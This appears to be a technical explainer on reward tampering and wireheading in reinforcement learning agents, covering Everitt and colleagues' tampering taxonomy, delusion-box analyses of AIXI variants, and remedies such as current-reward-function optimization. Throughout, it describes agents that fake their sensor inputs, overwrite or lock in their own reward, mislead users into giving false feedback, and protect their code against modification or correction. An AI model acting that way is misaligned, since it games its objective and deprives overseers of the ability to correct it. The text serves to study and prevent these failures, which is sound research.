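Defining tampering with the reward function's input as any improper change to Θᴼ would miss some cases. Suppose the vacuum cleaner holds up a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. The lens, chip and software work as before. If Sₜ is a complete description of the world, it includes the photograph, and the camera produces the correct image for that state. Θᴼ has not changed, and the reward arrives by the path A₁ → S₂ → Oᴿ₂ → R₂, just as it would if the robot had cleaned the floor.

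The definition therefore has to refer only to the features of the state that matter to the task. Let F(Sₜ) stand for these features, such as which parts of the floor are clean. The designer expects F(Sₜ) and Oᴿₜ to be related in a certain way. For example, when the floor is dirty, the reward function should receive a picture of a dirty floor. Everitt and colleagues say that **an agent tampers with the reward function's input when it improperly pushes this relation outside its intended range.** Using the photograph is tampering in this sense, even though the camera works perfectly.

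A modeller can include the photograph in the diagram by having Θᴼ cover everything other than F(Sₜ) that affects the camera's picture, such as the lighting and objects in front of the lens. Sₜ then describes only the rest. This is easy in a gridworld, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a real room may have no clear boundary between the state and the things that affect how a sensor presents it.

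### A gridworld with fake diamonds

The second tampering gridworld already has this division. Sₜ records the positions of the agent and the real rocks and diamonds, and Θᴼₜ records which parts of the view are fake. The agent sees only nine cells, its own and the eight around it. The reward function takes this same view as input and counts the rocks and diamonds that appear to be in the goal area. An honest agent therefore has to bring a diamond to the goal area and then stay close enough to keep it in view.

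Two special cells lie in the upper left of the grid, and a wall separates them from the goal area. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to its camera, and each hides whatever is really in that part of the view.

A fake diamond gives no reward in most of the grid because it doesn't appear to be in the goal area, so the agent has to carry it to a position where it does. The plan with the highest observed reward is to keep visiting the diamond cell until all nine parts of the view show diamonds, and then stand at the goal area. If four cells of the goal area are within view, the agent observes a reward of 4 per step, compared with the 1 it could have had with one real diamond. The intended reward is 0 if the goal area is really empty, and negative if there are rocks behind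 the fakes.

Once the fakes cover the agent's whole view, it sees nine diamonds wherever it goes and can no longer find the gap in the wall. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent would do well to explore first, memorize the way to the goal area and only then collect the fakes.

In the diagram, this drawback appears as a second path from the sensor settings to the reward, Θᴼ₂ → Oᴬ₂ ⇢ A₂ → S₃ → Oᴿ₃ → R₃. The agent needs informative observations to choose good later actions, so when Oᴬ and Oᴿ are the same variable, falsifying the reward function's input also corrupts the agent's own observations. With separate sensors, this restraint disappears, and nothing stops an agent from taking complete control of the reward function's input. For example, the vacuum cleaner can hang a photograph under the ceiling camera and still steer by its laser scanner as well as before.

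A shared sensor gives little protection, though, because it deters tampering only if the agent will need the information that tampering destroys. Here the walls do not move, so an agent with a good memory can manage without seeing them. The agent may also be able to falsify only the part of the view that affects its reward. If four of the nine cells in view will lie over the goal area, it can fake those four and leave the other five clear. A self-driving car would have more to lose by covering its cameras in traffic, though not necessarily once it had parked.

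An experiment by Opryshko and colleagues shows how weak the restraint can be. In their gridworld, Tomato Watering, tomatoes dry out at random and the agent has to keep watering them. A bucket in the grid makes every cell look like a watered tomato to the agent. The intended reward counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. The standard DDQN learned to use the bucket. It could then no longer see which tomatoes were dry, but it didn't need that information to collect reward while deluded.

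### How to classify a case

Before classifying a case, an analyst has to write down the task features, the implemented reward function, what that function sees, the conditions on changing it, and the intended range of the relation between features and input. The analyst can then go through these questions in order:

1. Did the agent's actions cause the problem? If a storm or a hacker changed the reward process, this was an accident or an attack. If the user changed it in the way the designer expected, it was a correction.
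2. Did the agent influence the reward function, or the feedback that trains it, by breaking one of the conditions? If so, it tampered with the reward function. Preventing a correction counts too.
3. Did the agent improperly push the relation between the task features and the reward function's input outside the intended range? If so, it tampered with the input.
4. If the answers to questions 2 and 3 are both no, did the agent still earn a high observed reward for something with a low intended reward? If so, this is gaming.

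An agent can do both kinds of tampering at once, so a yes to question 2 shouldn't end the inquiry. Here are the answers for some of the examples in Everitt and colleagues:

| Case | Reward function improperly changed? | Input outside its intended range? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that maintains a computer system overwrites its own reward | yes | no | reward-function tampering |
| A robot talks its user into giving false feedback | yes | no | reward-function tampering |
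| A robot hand only appears to hold an object, and a human rater is fooled | no | yes | reward-input tampering |
| A car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived | no | yes | reward-input tampering |
| A robot puts a picture in front of its camera | no | yes | reward-input tampering |
| An elevator earns reward for short waiting times and never lets anyone out | no | no | gaming |

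The maintenance program is a hypothetical system that looks after a computer network. While examining a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that matches its own reward almost perfectly. It then finds that changing this variable can raise its reward far above the normal level. It makes the change and starts encrypting the whole system with a secret key so that nobody can lower the value again.

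The two cases with a misled human have different answers because the person goes wrong in different ways. In the robot hand case, which really happened, the agent was supposed to grasp an object but placed its hand so that it only looked that way to a non-expert rater. The rater's standards hadn't changed, and with a better view the rater would have given the right answer. In the other case, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife. The user sees the rocks correctly but now asks for the wrong thing, and the reward model learns from that request.

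An analyst must also decide in advance what counts as the implemented reward function. If the rater directly gives the hand its reward, the rater is the reward function, and the misleading view is a false input. If the rater's answers train a separate reward model, the misleading view also produces bad training data, so the agent has tampered with the reward function through the feedback used to train it.

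The result is the same even if the car's GPS receiver has had its bug since it left the factory, because the designer expected the reading to follow the car's real position and the car's own actions made the reading differ from it. If the receiver had failed during an ordinary drive, the failure would count as an accident under question 1.

The elevator example shows why gaming needs a different kind of repair. Because people hate waiting, a designer might set the reward to the negative of total waiting time. The best policy is then to pick everyone up promptly and never drop them off. If the designer also counts travel time, the elevator serves the lower floors well but ignores the upper ones when it is busy. Squaring each person's total time penalizes long delays heavily enough to produce sensible behaviour. The sensors and the program worked throughout, so the designer had to change what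 the program rewarded.

### A changed function or a changed result

It is reasonable to count everything from the reward function's input to the number the agent receives as part of the implemented reward function. By this definition, the maintenance program changed its reward function even if it only overwrote the result and left the program that computes the reward intact. Kumar and colleagues argue that this distinction makes no difference if the feedback the agent observes is identical. An agent that replaces the reward program with one that always returns 10 receives the same numbers as an agent that leaves the program alone and changes every result to 10 on the way, so both will learn the same behaviour.

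A modeller does have to represent how long the change lasts. In REALab, which stores rewards in physical blocks, one common design uses a base block and an offset block, and the reward is the distance between them along one axis. Each time the platform writes a new reward, it places the offset block correctly relative to the *original* position of the base block. If the agent pushes the offset block, the next write corrects the error. If it pushes the base block, every later reading is wrong by the same amount. Pushing the offset block can therefore represent causing a user to give one false answer, and pushing the base block can represent changing the user's preferences permanently. This representation is crude because, for instance, the agent can't use the blocks to permanently raise its reward for just one kind of action, as it could by editing a program.

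Some of the proposed remedies require that the agent can consult the reward program directly. The difference between the reward function and its result then matters again, because changing the delivered number has no effect on an agent that never uses it.

False inputs are harder to represent in the same scheme. REALab's formal model corrupts only the feedback, and assumes that the feedback provider receives the current state and action correctly. A covered camera can still be modelled as a corruption of the reward that the uncovered camera would have led to, but the model then no longer shows that the camera was the cause. The simulation is more realistic here, because the agent can also interfere with the readings that the feedback provider relies on.

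### What counts as the intended range

The definition of input tampering depends on an intended range, which someone has to choose. A robot vacuum cleaner can change the relation between the floor and the picture by wiping its lens, turning on a lamp, or dimming the lights until the dust no longer shows. Most owners would be pleased with the first two actions and object to the third. All three change the picture without changing the floor, so a test based on cause and effect alone cannot sort them correctly.

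A designer could set a numerical limit, for example that the camera's score must stay within five points of the real percentage of clean floor. This would settle the case of the dimmed lights. But the designer would still have to choose the number, and somebody would have to measure the floor without the camera to check that the score stays within the limit during use.

Kumar and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a personal assistant increases the magnification of its user's screen. This mostly affects the user's work, but it also makes some questions harder to notice in a satisfaction survey the user fills in on that screen. Few people would call this tampering if the user had asked for larger text. But most would if the assistant had learned that magnification hides the questions on which it scores badly, even though the survey receives the same answers in both cases.

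Where to draw the line between input tampering and gaming is also a choice. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues note that input tampering can be seen as a special case of gaming, because a better reward function would have checked whether the diamonds in the picture were real. They still treat the two separately because their proposed remedy for false inputs, basing rewards on what the agent believes about the world, does not help with an elevator that has a badly chosen formula.

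### Differences in terminology

The same paper uses different categories in its two main versions. The 2019 version has three types of reward tampering: with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with its input. The 2021 version has only two, because it treats tampering with feedback as a way of tampering with the reward function. The 2019 version also contrasts the agent's reward with "user utility" and looks for "tampering incentives", while the 2021 version contrasts observed reward with intended reward and looks for instrumental goals.

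In the 2019 version of the first gridworld, the two values start out correct and there is no user in the grid, so any change by the agent makes them wrong. The 2021 version starts with the wrong values and adds a user who corrects them, making it possible to show that an agent can also tamper by avoiding a correction.

Other writers classify these problems differently. Kaddour and colleagues keep the three types from 2019 and reserve "wireheading" for rewriting the reward function's source code. Africa and Ting use the word more broadly and treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. They separate it from exploiting a badly specified reward because better specification can fix that problem, whereas fixing wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

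Under Opryshko and colleagues' definition, an update to an agent's policy induces reward hacking if it raises the expected observed reward and lowers the expected intended reward. The definition covers both kinds of tampering as well as gaming. Because it depends only on the outcome, it would exclude an agent that learned to set its reward function to the correct values by stepping on both value cells, even though that agent would have tampered.

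Software collections have the same problem. DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a set of small test environments, gained a rocks-and-diamonds world in August 2019, but the list of safety problems in its documentation has no heading for reward tampering. Tomato Watering is listed under "reward gaming" with the boat race, although the bucket falsifies what the agent sees, while the boat only circles through real targets.

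## Working out which agents would use a delusion box

A delusion box lets an agent falsify its observations in any way it chooses, whereas the fake-diamond cell and the Tomato Watering bucket each allow only one fixed way. Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced the box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* to find out how an agent's goal affects whether it would use one. They considered four agents, which seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions and knowledge respectively, and concluded that all except the knowledge-seeker would use the box constantly.

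### An agent that considers every computable environment

All four agents are variants of AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. It treats every computer program that could produce observations in response to its actions as a hypothesis about the environment, and it considers shorter programs more likely. A program q with a length of |q| bits gets the weight

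ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|).

After each observation, the agent discards the programs that would have produced a different observation. If a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program remain, the shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

AIXI is not computable (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026), so nobody can build this agent exactly. Ring and Orseau use it to study the limits of agents we could build.

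Let h be the history of the agent's actions and observations so far. A utility function u(h) gives the history a number, and a weight w determines how much each future step counts. The agent takes the action a with the highest value v(ha), where

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

v(h) = w u(h) + maxₐ v(ha).

The first equation averages over the observations o that might follow the action, using the probabilities from the remaining programs. The second adds the weighted utility at this step to the value of the best next action. The four agents differ only in u and w:

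| Agent | Utility | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizer | the reward in the latest observation, between 0 and 1 | the next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeker | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | all steps, but each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it correctly predicted the latest observation, and otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally |
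| Knowledge-seeker | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all programs that fit the history | only the step m steps ahead |

The last utility is higher when fewer hypotheses survive, so it rewards the agent for observations that rule out a lot.

### What the box does

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment and a delusion box. Each action has two parts, a program d and an ordinary action. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation oᴱ, and the box then applies the program, so the agent receives

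o = d(oᴱ).

At first, d leaves observations unchanged. If the agent chooses a program that turns every picture into one of a clean floor, it sees a clean floor wherever it goes. The inner environment doesn't receive d as input, so nothing in it reacts to the agent's choice of program.

The box stands for any shortcut of this kind that a real agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to think a box is as likely to exist as their argument requires.

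### The reward-maximizer's threshold

Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist. The argument compares the average reward per step of two plans:

1. The agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, it can supply a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't, the agent still can't get less than 0. The plan is therefore worth at least p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.
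2. The agent doesn't use the box. If the box exists, the agent gets r on average. If it doesn't, the agent can't get more than 1. The plan is therefore worth at most pr + (1 − p).
3. Using the box is certainly better if p > pr + (1 − p). Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(2 − r) > 1.

**The reward-maximizer therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r).**

| Average reward without the box, r | Probability at which the agent must use the box |
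|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 | no probability is high enough |

An agent that already gets a lot of reward has less to gain from the box, so it needs to be surer that the box exists. At r = 1 it can't gain anything.

These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes the worst case for using the box, in which the agent gets nothing if it tries a box that isn't there and would otherwise have received the maximum reward in that world. Suppose instead that the agent would get 0.5 from ordinary work whether or not the box exists. Trying the box is still worth at least p, so the agent tries it once p exceeds 0.5. If it could keep working while it tried the box, it would have a reason to try at any p above zero.

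### The goal-seeker needs much less evidence

Suppose a robot's goal is to observe a key, an open door and the street, in that order. The shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal has three steps, and a delusion box can produce it directly. Getting the real key and walking out takes ten steps.

Each step of delay halves the value, so success after n steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ. If the box exists with probability p, faking the observations is worth at least p × 2⁻³. The real route is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The robot therefore uses the box once

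p > 2⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻³ = 2⁻⁷,

which is 1/128, or a little under 0.8%. In general, if the fake takes f steps and the real route takes n, the threshold is 2^(f − n). It falls by half for every extra step the real route takes, so a goal-seeker with a long task ahead of it would try even a very unlikely shortcut. If the real route also takes three steps, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives the robot no reason to cheat.

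This result depends heavily on the steep discount. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1%, the same calculation would give a threshold of 0.99⁷, or about 0.93.

### Predictions and knowledge

A prediction-seeker can make its world easier to predict by programming the box to output the same thing forever. Until it is confident that it has a box, it learns from its mistakes. It always predicts the observation with the most weight behind it, so each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The remaining weight can never fall below the true program's weight, because no observation contradicts the true program. If the true program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent can make up to about 1,000 errors before it has learned how its world works.

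It takes fewer errors to learn that the world contains a box, because many different programs contain one and their combined weight is greater than that of the single true program. If that combined weight is 2⁻²⁰, about 20 errors are enough. Ring and Orseau argue that once more than half of the remaining weight is on worlds with a box, the agent will immediately program the box to produce a predictable sequence and will make no more errors. It will then never learn the rest of its environment.

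A predictable sequence is useless to the knowledge-seeker. Suppose it knows that it has a box and has two equally likely hypotheses about the inner environment, one predicting that the next observation will be 0 and the other that it will be 1. If it makes the box output 0, both hypotheses remain possible. Counting only these two hypotheses and setting their total weight to 1, its utility is −1. If it lets the real observation through, one hypothesis is ruled out and its utility rises to −0.5. The agent can't learn about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it has to let real observations through.

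Ring and Orseau state this result only for the optimal knowledge-seeker, which fully knows the true environment when it chooses its actions but still gets its utility from ρ. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*. It might still use the box occasionally, for instance to find out what the box does.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, states another condition, that the box must not be able to generate random observations. Suppose the box in the example above could pick one of four symbols at random. Each would have a probability of 1/4, so the agent's utility would be −0.25. That is better than the −0.5 it gets by looking at the world, so it would watch the box's noise instead. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe the same weakness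 in a later version of this agent that maximizes the entropy, or unpredictability, of its observations.

They also give an example in which that agent chooses an action that can't teach it anything. The agent is in one of two possible environments and doesn't know which. After action α, one environment outputs 0 with probability 0.1, the other outputs 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise the interaction ends. After action β, both environments output 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise the interaction ends. Only α can show which environment the agent is in, but the entropy formula gives α about 0.43 and β 0.5. This happens because the probabilities of the possible outputs add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, α scores 1 and β scores 0.

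Rescaling doesn't solve the problem with noise, but a further version, the information-seeking agent, does. This agent maximizes how much it expects to learn about which environment it is in, and random noise doesn't help with that. Ring and Orseau's conclusion therefore seems right for an agent that seeks information about the world, but their formula for knowledge doesn't quite describe such an agent.

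### Which agents go blind

The reward-maximizer's observation consists of a reward and other information about the world. The agent can use the box to set the reward to 1 and leave the rest unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and see as well as before. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have no separate reward to change, so they have to replace the observations themselves and cannot observe the world while they use the box.

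The fake diamonds had a drawback for the agent because they also hid the way to the goal area. A delusion box has no such drawback for a reward-maximizer. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a gridworld with the same kind of shortcut. If the agent visits a certain tile, it can replace all its rewards with the largest number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶.

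The original meaning of wireheading also fits an agent less well if it has no reward signal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the delusion box precisely analogous to the rats' electrodes for the reward-maximizer, but an extrapolation for the other agents.

### What changes if the agent can die

So far nothing can harm the agent while it uses the box. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, because its policy stays the same whatever happens in the environment. Ring and Orseau then drop this assumption by placing the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the code. The agent is now mortal in the sense that a change to its code can stop it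 from pursuing its utility.

For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't. They then show that the optimal reward-maximizer behaves exactly like this agent under two special conditions:

- The only possible replacement for the agent's code is a "simpleton" program. It always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
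- The box can change the reward without hiding anything. The agent still receives the complete output of the inner environment, including the true reward, as part of its other information.

The optimal agent sets its reward to 1 if its code is intact, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton has replaced the code. The two agents therefore have the same utility at every step. They also look equally far ahead, so the same actions are best for both. Over 100 steps, an agent that keeps its code for 60 steps collects a total reward of 60, however well it does the task. The true reward matters only if it helps the agent foresee threats to its code.

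The result depends largely on the first condition. If the replacement program set the reward to 1 instead of 0, the total would be 100 whether or not the original code survived, and the agent would have no reason to protect that code. The result also covers only an agent that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave similarly, and identically in the limit.

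For the other agents, survival can conflict with using the box:

- **The goal-seeker** may need real observations to stay safe, but has to replace them to fake its goal. It might first find a safe place, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might also just pursue the real goal.
- **The prediction-seeker** faces the same problem. Looking out for danger means receiving observations that it may fail to predict.
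- **The knowledge-seeker** has to survive in order to keep learning, but survival alone gains it nothing. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that it doesn't turn into a survival agent, though the threat of death makes it more cautious.

The sign of the rewards matters too. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies a simpler form of death, in which the agent receives no more observations or rewards. The paper proves that a reward-maximizer values death the same as a state that gives reward 0 forever. If rewards can't be negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death.

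We can see this reversal in an example from a second paper by Wyeth and Hutter. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a dangerous one that has a 50% chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives 2. If each step of delay halves a reward's value, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent should take the risk. In Ring and Orseau's model, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the box gives the maximum, which makes survival as attractive as it can be.

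*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also questions whether AIXI has any beliefs about death. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match the chance of dying, and suggest that one can just as naturally treat it as ignorance about what comes next.

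If we accept the first interpretation, a learning agent may misjudge danger. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its estimated chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero, whatever the true chance is. AIXI may still believe that actions it hasn't taken are deadly. This is a reason to doubt that a learner would match the optimal survival agent, which knows the true risks.

### How much the argument proves

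Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard says that the arguments for the three agents that use the box are not complete proofs. The arguments are more rigorous for the reward-maximizer and the goal-seeker, whose thresholds follow from short inequalities, so anyone who rejects the thresholds has to reject an assumption. Ring and Orseau don't calculate how much the prediction-seeker gains by switching to the box, or say how often the knowledge-seeker might still use it.

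Hibbard also points out that the arguments don't depend on how AIXI calculates its probabilities. The reward-maximizer's threshold, for instance, contains only p and r. A much simpler agent would reach the same decision if it maximized expected reward, could plan ahead and thought a box likely enough. That AIXI is impossible to build is therefore a weak objection.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a small experiment. The agent could choose any of 20 states, each combining one of five situations in the world with one of four settings of its reward sensor. One setting reported the reward correctly, one reversed its sign, one always reported −3 and one always reported 3, the maximum. A reward-maximizing agent always chose a state with the last setting. But it already knew what reward the sensor would report in every state, so the experiment tested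 only what it would choose, not whether it would discover that setting.

### If the agent has not found the box

The assumption that the agent has learned about the box is strong. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI does not explore enough to overcome the bias in its prior. It eventually learns how much reward its own policy brings, but in general it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent that never tries to program the box may therefore never find out that it works. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI need not converge to the best behaviour.

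Ring and Orseau rely on this kind of failure elsewhere in their paper. They describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes the action again, so it won't notice if the environment later becomes harmless. A reward-maximizer with a similar belief about the box would also leave it alone.

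Without the assumption, we can conclude only that the agent will use the box if it finds it. That is still a problem for a designer, because the usual fix for poor exploration makes the agent more likely to find the box. For example, Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that switches to seeking information whenever there is enough left to learn. This helps it find better ways of earning reward, including a delusion box. Metoyer observes that in most research on tampering, exploiting the reward channel is the best policy under the reward the agent optimizes, and the open question is whether agents find it.

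### If utility depends on the world

None of the four utility functions refers to the inner environment. The utility of the reward-maximizer and the goal-seeker depends only on what they observe, so a real success and a perfect fake have the same utility. To fix this, Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the environment.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof of what changes. Let s be the state of the world apart from the agent's sensors, and let d be what the agent has done to the sensors. An action leads to the combination (s, d) with probability B(s, d | a). If utility depends only on s, the expected utility of the action is

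Σₛ,d B(s, d | a) u(s) = Σₛ B(s | a) u(s).

The sensor setting disappears from the sum, so falsifying the observations can't by itself raise the value of an action. A chess agent that gets a utility of 1 for a winning position on the real board has to win the game to get it. The proof concerns a single decision, and it shows only that the agent has no reason to use the box, not that it has a reason to avoid it.

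An agent whose utility depends on the state of the world can still have an incentive to tamper with its sensor, because the sensor is part of the world too. Suppose the chess agent's utility is the number its reward sensor displays. This utility is a function of the complete state (s, d), but the agent would still set the sensor to 1. The designer has to choose a utility function that ignores d, which requires knowing which parts of the agent's world model represent the sensors and which represent the chessboard.

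A designer could also make utility depend on the agent's actions, which the reward-maximizer and the goal-seeker ignore. Ring and Orseau's formal definition allows this, and the actions include every program the agent has sent to the box. The designer could therefore give a utility of 0 to any history in which the agent altered its observations. This is easy in the model, where the program is a separate part of each action, labelled d. In a real robot, the designer would have to identify every action that has the same effect, including holding up a photograph.

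An agent that judges plans by its current reward function would not value a falsified reward signal, but it could still use the box to falsify the observations that the reward function takes as input.

In their 2025 paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions over complete histories, which covers the agents of Hibbard and Orseau. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function of this kind. The extension gives designers more utility functions to choose from, but they still need one that a delusion box can't satisfy.

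Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of their agents that behaves as designed. But most designers want an agent to do something other than learn. In his 2014 book, Hibbard adds that knowledge-seekers can still take harmful actions to achieve their goals, so an agent that leaves the box alone isn't necessarily safe.

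Letting the agent learn its goal from rewards may not help either. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent could never tell from its observations whether its goal was the state of the world that the reward was meant to indicate or the sending of the reward. They conclude that, under a few assumptions, the agent would have an incentive to intervene in how people provide the reward.

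## Removing the incentive to change the reward function

A designer can try to protect the reward function from the agent by isolating or encrypting it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They prefer to change how the agent scores its plans, so that the agent gains nothing by changing the reward function.

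### One change of formula

At time k, a standard agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where the sum runs over all future steps. Current-reward-function optimization, or current-RF optimization, replaces Θₜ with Θₖ:

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The agent now scores every predicted state by the settings in place when it makes the decision. Later settings have no arrow into these rewards. The current settings do, and different ones might give the agent a higher score, but they come before the action Aₖ, so the agent can't influence them.

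In the gridworld with value cells, the settings start at −1 for the diamond and +1 for each of the two rocks. Here is how the two formulas score two plans once the agent has everything in place:

| Plan | Score per step by the settings then in force | Score per step by the starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Step on the diamond's value cell, then gather all three items | 3 | 1 |
| Gather both rocks | 2 | 2 |

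The standard agent prefers the first plan and the current-RF agent prefers the second. The designer wants neither plan, because the starting settings are wrong. However, the current-RF agent has no reason to step on the value cell.

To calculate the new sum, the agent needs query access to the reward function, which means it can find out what reward the function would give for a state that hasn't occurred. In the gridworld, the designer can provide this by telling the agent how the value cells determine the reward. Delivering a reward at each step is not enough, because that reward applies only to the agent's current state. Everitt and Hutter, who called the method "simulation optimization", contrast a standard agent, which simulates the evaluations it will receive, with one that simulates what will happen and evaluates the result.

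### From Gödel machines to observation-utility agents

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs. If the search finds a proof that a rewrite would bring more utility than leaving the code alone, the program makes the rewrite. It can also replace its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one.

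This rule protects whatever the old function counts, which may be the wrong thing. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of future reward *inputs*. He notes that if the machine could maximize this sum by repeating a single action that activates its pleasure centre, it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, while keeping its utility function. Preventing tampering therefore also requires a utility function that scores predicted events instead of the rewards the machine expects to receive.

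Daniel Dewey made this distinction in 2011 with observation-utility maximizers, his term for agents that apply a utility function to the observations they predict. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the difference with a black box that issues rewards. An agent that tries to get high rewards from the box has a reason to take control of it, even if the box punishes attempts to do so. If the agent instead runs the predicted outcome of each plan through the box as it is now, a plan to break into the box gets the score the current box gives to that outcome, which is low if the box was well designed.

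Also in 2011, Orseau and Ring studied agents that can change their own code. Hibbard then proved that an agent will not modify itself if it judges modifications by its present utility function and requires a strict improvement. He thought the requirement reasonable, since there is no point in making an effort for no gain. But it leaves open what an agent would do if a modification did not change its score.

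### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next utility function or policy. The agent can choose any modification at any time, which overestimates what a real agent could do.

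Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation, the highest possible value. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies the value of utility by 0.9, so a constant utility of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that playing well brings an average utility of 0.5 per step, worth 5 in total. After the command, the agent would have no reason to choose good moves, and its moves would bring 0.1 per step by the original utility function, worth 1 in total. The three agents then compare the options as follows:

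| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee its changed behaviour? | Value of the command | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | makes no difference | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | the one it has now | no | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | the one it has now | yes | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep playing well after the command, so it is indifferent to typing it and might do so by accident. The realistic agent plays chess instead of typing the command.

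Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of all three results. For the hedonistic agent, no policy can be worth more than a constant utility of 1, so always choosing that utility function is optimal. For the ignorant agent, replacing one modification with another leaves the predicted future and its score unchanged. The proof for the realistic agent goes step by step:

1. Suppose the agent's present policy is optimal according to its original utility function.
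2. Suppose it could hand over to a new policy that would act worse, by the same function, after some possible observation.
3. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so handing over would lower the expected utility.
4. An optimal policy therefore doesn't hand over to such a successor. Whatever successor it does choose is also optimal, and the same argument applies at the next step.

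This is stronger than Hibbard's result, which shows only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but it can equally well choose one that does modify itself. The 2016 theorem shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. The theorem covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so a successor might act badly in situations that never arise.

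A designer could also assign a low utility to all self-modification. But this would also discourage useful changes, such as an agent rewriting its code to make the same decisions faster.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that have to work this out by reasoning about their own code, and that approve a modification only after finding a suitable proof. If the agent's logic lets it reason too freely about itself, the logic becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if the logic is too weak, the agent can't approve obviously good ones. According to *Embedded Agency*, the solutions so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as ones that aim for an acceptable result instead of the best one.

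Even with perfect foresight, a realistic agent keeps its original utility function when its designers want to correct it. It may also stop exploring, because trying random actions usually lowers expected utility.

### When the objective changes

A current-RF agent uses Θₖ at time k and Θₖ₊₁ at the next step. If the two differ, the agent may undo its own work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for a diamond. This is called time-inconsistency, and Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

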